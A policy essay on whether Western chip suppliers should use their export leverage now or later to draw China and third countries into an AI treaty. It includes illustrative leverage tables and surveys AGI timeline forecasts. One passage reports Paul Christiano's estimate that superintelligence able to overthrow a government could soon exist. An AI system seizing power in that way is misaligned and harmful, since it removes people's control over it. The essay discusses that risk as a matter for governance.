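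Once China has its own advanced chip industry, access to Western chips will no longer keep it in the treaty. It would stay only if it valued the limits on the United States and feared what unrestricted AI projects might do. Washington would therefore have to keep its own side of the bargain, which makes the arrangement closer to arms control than to a sale of chips. Regular reviews could give China more say as its industry grew, and Powell's argument seems to support this.

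Congress may soon limit what Washington can offer China. The AI Overwatch Act, another of the bills attached to the defence package, would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to Faisal. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. If it passed this month, Washington could not offer Blackwell chips in return for Chinese membership until at least mid-2028, unless the law changed. Washington could still offer limits on American AI development, which might matter more to Beijing.

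An agreement between the supplier states and third countries alone would leave China free to sell to any country that refused to join or decided to leave. Egypt took advantage of a similar rivalry after the United States withdrew its offer to help pay for the Aswan High Dam in 1956. It turned to the Soviet Union, which agreed to finance the dam two years later. A Gulf state with both American and Chinese sellers could use a Chinese offer to demand weaker inspections without even switching. The supplier states would then have to decide how much of the treaty to give up to keep it as a member.

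## Whether to use the leverage now, build it up or hold it

The earlier example assumed that a state's demand for chips stayed at $10 billion a year, so every year of waiting weakened the suppliers' threat. Real demand is growing quickly, and Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, expect companies and governments to spend almost $1 trillion on data centres this year. A government that plans to build more each year can lose more each year if the chips stop coming, even if it is able to replace a larger share of them.

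### How leverage can grow while market share falls

The numbers in this example are illustrative. The yearly value of the chips, v, starts at $10 billion and grows by 30% a year. The replaceable share, s, starts at 10% and rises by 10 percentage points a year.

| Year | v ($bn) | s | Loss from a cut-off ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10% | 9.0 |
| 2 | 13.0 | 20% | 10.4 |
| 3 | 16.9 | 30% | 11.8 |
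| 4 | 22.0 | 40% | 13.2 |
| 5 | 28.6 | 50% | 14.3 |
| 6 | 37.1 | 60% | 14.9 |
| 7 | 48.3 | 70% | 14.5 |
| 8 | 62.7 | 80% | 12.5 |

A five-year cut-off that began now would cost the state about $59 billion. If it began three years later, it would cost about $69 billion. The suppliers' leverage would grow even though the share of chips that only they could provide fell from 90% to 60%.

The gain would not last. A cut-off after five years would cost the state $50 billion, and one after six only $35 billion. The result also depends on fast growth, because a three-year wait would weaken the threat if v grew by less than about 22% a year.

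Pressure can change how fast s rises, in either direction.

| Yearly rise in s | Loss if the cut-off starts now ($bn) | Loss if it starts in three years ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 70 | 124 |
| 10 points | 59 | 69 |
| 15 points | 47 | 24 |

If pressure makes the share of chips the state can replace (s) rise by 15 points a year, the state can replace every chip from the seventh year, and the suppliers lose about half their leverage by waiting. If the suppliers slow the rise to 5 points a year, perhaps by withholding machines and components, waiting greatly increases their leverage.

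The 15-point case assumes that the pressure begins at once. If the suppliers instead made no threats for three years, and their first threat then started the faster rise, a cut-off at that point would cost the state $44 billion, nearly as much as the $47 billion it would cost today. The suppliers would therefore lose much less leverage by waiting quietly than by applying pressure for years without reaching an agreement.

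The cost of membership may grow too. Suppose membership costs the state $2.4 billion this year and that the cost also rises by 30% a year, because the state turns away more training business each year. Over five years, membership would cost about $22 billion if the state joined now and $48 billion if it joined three years later. With p at one half, the threat is worth $29 billion now and $35 billion in three years, so the state would join now but not in three years. Growing demand is a reason to wait only if the state wants its extra chips mainly for work that the treaty allows.

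### What the calculation leaves out

Suppliers can repeat a threat that worked, but they can give each concession only once. Once Washington has licensed a chip in return for an investment pledge, it can't also trade that chip for AI rules. Washington could also use the same chips to pursue many other goals. *The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024) lists things that American officials might want in return, including distance from Huawei, votes at the United Nations, military bases and climate commitments.

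Another reason to wait is that within two years the suppliers should know much more about how dangerous AI is becoming and how well China's new lithography machines work. Low and colleagues advise watching whether Chinese chipmakers put domestic machines into production, and paying little attention to announcements of single breakthroughs. They also cite senior figures in China's chip industry, whose suggested target for the five-year plan to 2030 includes trial operation of a fully domestic 7 nm production line. If SMIC were making saleable chips on Chinese immersion machines by 2028, the suppliers would know they had less time than most forecasts imply.

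However, as *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) explains, an agreement is worth less once dangerous systems exist. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which inspectors can find, but the finished model can run on a cluster of a few chips. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Training also leaves many copies on different machines, and no government could prove to another that it had deleted them all. If a treaty is signed only after someone has trained a dangerous model, inspectors will have to monitor how people use small clusters as well as large training runs.

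A second illustrative calculation combines these considerations. Suppose a treaty is worth 100 to the suppliers if AI proves as dangerous as they fear, and minus 40 if it doesn't, because the limits would be needless. If they think the two outcomes equally likely, signing now is worth 30 on average. If they wait two years, they will know whether the danger is real and will sign only if it is. But by then someone may have built a dangerous system, which would cut the treaty's value to 20.

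If there is a 20% chance of that, the treaty is worth 84 on average when the suppliers need it, so waiting is worth half as much, 42. Signing now is worth 30, so they should wait unless the delay makes a deal at least 29% less likely. If the chance is 50%, waiting is also worth only 30, and any loss of leverage makes it worse than signing now.

### Whether dangerous AI or Chinese machines will come first

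Researchers disagree about that chance by roughly this much. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo discuss an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own development until it is more competent than any human expert. Erdil puts the chance of this before 2029 at around 20%, and Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. On the numbers above, waiting two years would be reasonable given Erdil's estimate but not Kokotajlo's.

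Other forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI) but define it differently. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, uses "minimal AGI" for a system that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. "Full AGI" would also match exceptional human achievements, such as new scientific theories, and Legg expects it three to six years after minimal AGI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. Digg reported that in November 2026 Legg gave minimal AGI a provisional 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

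The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives a much later date. The institute asked its panel when most panellists would agree that AGI exists, assuming that happens this century, and the median expert said 2050. Under its demanding definition, AGI must beat strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

| Event | Forecaster | Date |
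|---|---|---|
| Minimal AGI | Legg | 65% chance before 2028 |
| AI more competent than any human expert | Kokotajlo and Erdil | Over 50% and about 20% before 2029 |
| High-volume production of Chinese immersion DUV machines | UBS | 2028 to 2031 |
| Full AGI | Legg | Three to six years after minimal AGI |
| Chinese immersion DUV making 7 nm chips at scale | Low and colleagues | Mid-2030s |
| Chinese EUV in large-scale use | Low and colleagues | Late 2030s |
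| Full automation of work | Erdil | 2040 (median) |
| AGI | Forecasting Research Institute panel | 2050 (median) |

Recent experience favours the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events, were among those who underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and events they expected within six months took six to 18 months. If Legg's forecast slipped in the same proportion, minimal AGI would probably arrive by early 2030. The panel's date looks too late to base plans on, although 18 months is a short test of a forecast that runs to 2050.

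None of these milestones exactly marks the arrival of a dangerous system. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could substantially help develop a more harmful successor, and such a model might fall short of even minimal AGI.

If Legg is right, the most dangerous systems will arrive while the suppliers still have most of their leverage. The deadline for a treaty is then the arrival of those systems, which leaves little time. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took about five years to go from the first American draft in 1965 to entry into force in 1970. An AI treaty that took as long would enter into force in late 2031. If the panel is right, China will have its own advanced machines a decade or more before AGI, and the treaty will have to keep its members through the 2040s without the leverage of chip supply. The suppliers could then spend a few years improving the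 terms, but they would still need to sign before the mid-2030s.

Early progress in AI could also end the lithography chokepoint sooner. Low and colleagues point out that EUV machines run on millions of lines of code, which AI can already help to write, and that automated laboratories could speed up experiments. However, much of the work would still depend on slow physical tests.

If the shortest forecasts are right, there is no time for a treaty. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, sees a one in three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year if nobody slows down (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He wants AI companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models from theft. Companies and their governments could do that in months.

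### How AI forecasts divide the export strategies

Beliefs about these dates also shape what people want to do with American chips. After dozens of interviews in 2024, Winter-Levy described three strategies. Supporters of one, control, would keep advanced chips, large data centres and model weights within a small group of allies. They often expect sudden breakthroughs within a few years, so they think even a short lead is worth protecting. They also worry that a host government could seize a data centre just before a breakthrough, or that chip sales could turn a two-way race into one among several countries.

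Supporters of diffusion want to sell chips widely and quickly. They often expect AI to spread through economies over decades, as electricity did, and think the first seller in each market will keep its customers because switching is expensive. They also think the West's control of chip supply is temporary, but they want to use it to win customers before Huawei can.

The third strategy, leverage, trades access to chips for concessions. Some of its supporters would ask only for AI safety and security measures, such as incident reports, protection of model weights and checks on data centre customers. Others would ask for any foreign policy concession they could get for the chips, before American leverage "wastes away" as Chinese production grows.

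A treaty strategy has to combine parts of the first two strategies, because a state gains nothing by joining if Washington won't sell to it and has no reason to join if Washington sells it everything without conditions. But Winter-Levy warns that, in bargaining, Washington could give up a major technology for minor concessions, or ask too much and send buyers to China. The Gulf deals look more like the first mistake, at least on AI rules, because Washington announced large chip sales without any limits on training.

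### Bargaining with China now or after tighter controls

Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, argued for an early deal with Beijing. They thought export controls had slowed China but could not stop it from eventually getting very powerful AI. They therefore wanted Washington to negotiate before Beijing fully mobilised its industry, and to reassure Chinese leaders that American AI was not meant to threaten their rule. Otherwise, they feared, Beijing might cut corners on safety or speed up plans to invade Taiwan.

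The suppliers have already lost some leverage, because China now makes its chipmakers buy domestic equipment and has begun producing immersion DUV machines. But Huawei's output is still so far below Nvidia's that the suppliers have lost only a small part of their leverage over large-scale AI.

Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, puts more weight on threats. The paper argues that China will not accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, so Washington should be prepared to seek a mutual deal by threatening to throttle trade. The threat makes refusal worse for China, but the terms still have to offer it more than second place. A cap on training would offer more than a freeze, because Chinese companies could keep improving until they caught up with American companies at the cap.

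McGuire argues for tightening chip controls first in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, which the Council on Foreign Relations published before the May summit in Beijing. He thinks China sees safety talks as a way to get technology. At the two countries' only official AI dialogue, in 2024, Washington sent technical experts to discuss shared risks, but Beijing sent diplomats who complained about chip controls.

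On this view, China will not bargain seriously while it thinks it can catch up. McGuire estimated that China was eight months behind, and that closing the loopholes in the controls could widen the gap to 18 or 24 months. China might then fear American AI enough to want limits on it. It would also be more likely to comply, because it would expect the United States to detect cheating and retaliate. McGuire rejects relaxing the controls in the hope that China acts in good faith. McGuire also rejects waiting for an AI equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis, which frightened Washington and Moscow into signing a hotline agreement and a partial nuclear test ban within nine months.

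McGuire's plan would probably build leverage if it stopped machines and components, but might lose some if it mainly stopped finished chips. The larger problem is what each side would trade. McGuire wants to keep export controls out of the talks, so China could not get chips by agreeing to anything. It would get only limits on American AI. A two-year American lead would make China willing to sign, but it would also give the United States less reason to accept those limits and could lead it to refuse.

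Nuclear history gives little support to bargaining from a wide lead. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, it proposed the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union refused, and tested its own bomb three years later. The two countries first agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972, when their forces were roughly equal. McGuire could reply that the Soviet Union refused because it expected to catch up, but China expects to catch up too, and it has more money and industry than the Soviet Union had then.

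The choice may also affect whether China trusts the United States. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about AI timelines, but according to Patel, both think the United States should stop antagonising China if superintelligence will require a global treaty. Supporters of controls answer that Washington should relax them only as part of a deal, because it can't trade what it has already given away. Washington reopened H20 and H200 sales without getting any commitment on AI, which supports their argument. Washington could meet both concerns by keeping the present controls and stating exactly which ones it would lift in return for which commitments.

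Washington may end up tightening its chip controls without deliberately choosing that strategy. The November rule on rented compute closed one of the loopholes McGuire complained about, and the bills before Congress would close others. Those bills would put more pressure on China but wouldn't give Washington more to offer it.

### Keeping chip production concentrated

Barnett asks what governments would have to do now to be able to restrain AI later, if they ever decided to. Because so few factories make advanced chips, inspectors could track nearly all new ones, and Barnett calls this concentration a "governance asset". At a minimum, governments should sell chipmaking equipment only to places likely to accept a future inspection regime. They should also steer small buyers towards renting compute from large data centres, since scattered chips are hard to find again.

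Barnett sorts the ways of losing control by how easily governments could reverse them. A government that refuses inspections could later accept them. The spread of chips and factories would be difficult to reverse, and the creation of a dangerous model would be almost impossible to reverse. Nobody knows where the points of no return lie, so Barnett recommends acting before there are clear signs that one has been reached.

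This plan's great advantage is that it needs no treaty partner. It also suits a US administration that opposes strong rules on AI, as the current one does. The next president takes office in January 2029. If the first calculation is roughly right, the suppliers could wait until then without losing much leverage, but they would have to avoid using it for other things in the meantime.

Holding the leverage has drawbacks too. It requires continued controls on chipmaking machines, which the Dutch government is resisting, and China keeps building its own machines regardless. A government that hasn't decided what would prompt it to act will probably wait too long. It could commit in advance to open negotiations when, for example, a Chinese factory first makes 7 nm chips in volume on domestic machines, or an AI system can do most of an AI researcher's work.

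Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) doubts that the option is worth so much. It argues that smugglers get chips past the controls and that better algorithms reduce the need for hardware, citing DeepSeek, which released a competitive model far more cheaply than its American rivals. It adds that countries now also compete over how quickly people and companies adopt AI.

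The point about algorithms is strong. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a model takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, an equally capable one could be trained within the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ in about four years at the slow rate, or 14 months at the fast one. A small haven would then need far fewer chips to do something dangerous, and denying it chips would achieve less.

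Widespread use of AI, however, increases the suppliers' leverage, because a country that runs AI throughout its economy needs many chips, which raises v. Better algorithms could let people do the same work with fewer chips, but so far demand for chips has kept growing as efficiency has improved.

Chatham House would add limits on training compute, restrictions on who can use a model and how heavily, and identity checks on cloud customers. These measures would make evasion harder, but they cannot replace control of the hardware. Governments can enforce a training limit only if they know where the chips are, and they cannot restrict the use of a model like Kimi that anyone can download. The measures make more sense as terms that treaty members would accept in return for chips.

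### Why third countries call for earlier action

A potential haven state gets harder to influence with each delivery, because the suppliers cannot easily take back installed chips. Hosting chips also gives the state leverage. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare large hosts of AI compute to members of OPEC, the oil exporters' group, and argue that a host with even a single-digit percentage of world supply could do real damage if it could credibly take that share offline. The suppliers should therefore ask for AI rules when they license the chips, before the host has the chips and the leverage they bring.

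The suppliers could threaten states without AI rules with slower licences rather than a complete cut-off. The threat would be believable because the suppliers would still make the sale in the end. Even a delay would be expensive. Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model of a 100-megawatt data centre and found that a year's delay would cost an American one about $550 million, or 5.5% of its lifetime value, which is more than it would lose if electricity prices doubled. At the same rate, a one-gigawatt site would lose about $5.5 billion. Speed is also a selling point for the United Arab Emirates, where a large project typically takes 22 months from approval to first operation, against 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany.

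Hosts are just as sensitive to delays that nobody intends as a penalty. The United States took so long to grant licences for Microsoft's deal with G42 that Beijing cited the delay as proof that America was an unreliable partner, according to Emirati sources whom Winter-Levy interviewed. An open threat could do even more harm, so the suppliers would do better to publish a few conditions, such as inspections and a limit on training runs, and promise a quick licence to any state that meets them.

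Published conditions would also cover havens that nobody has foreseen, whereas special terms for one Gulf state might soon apply to the wrong country. The 22-month figure for the Emirates leaves out the war with Iran, which struck two Amazon data centres there in March 2026. In the model, a prolonged war would drop the Emirates from first to sixth among the ten countries studied. India would rise from fifth to second if it could build a year faster.

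If only chips mattered, the suppliers would have less to lose by waiting to negotiate with China. Beijing already assumes that Washington may cut it off, its demand is growing, and its hold over rare earths may weaken in the early 2030s. The stronger reason to negotiate soon is that dangerous AI may arrive within a few years.

As part of a deal, China would promise not to supply chips to states outside the treaty. Beijing would also give up the least by making this promise now, before it has many chips to export. If it kept the promise, the suppliers' leverage over third countries would outlast their lead in lithography.
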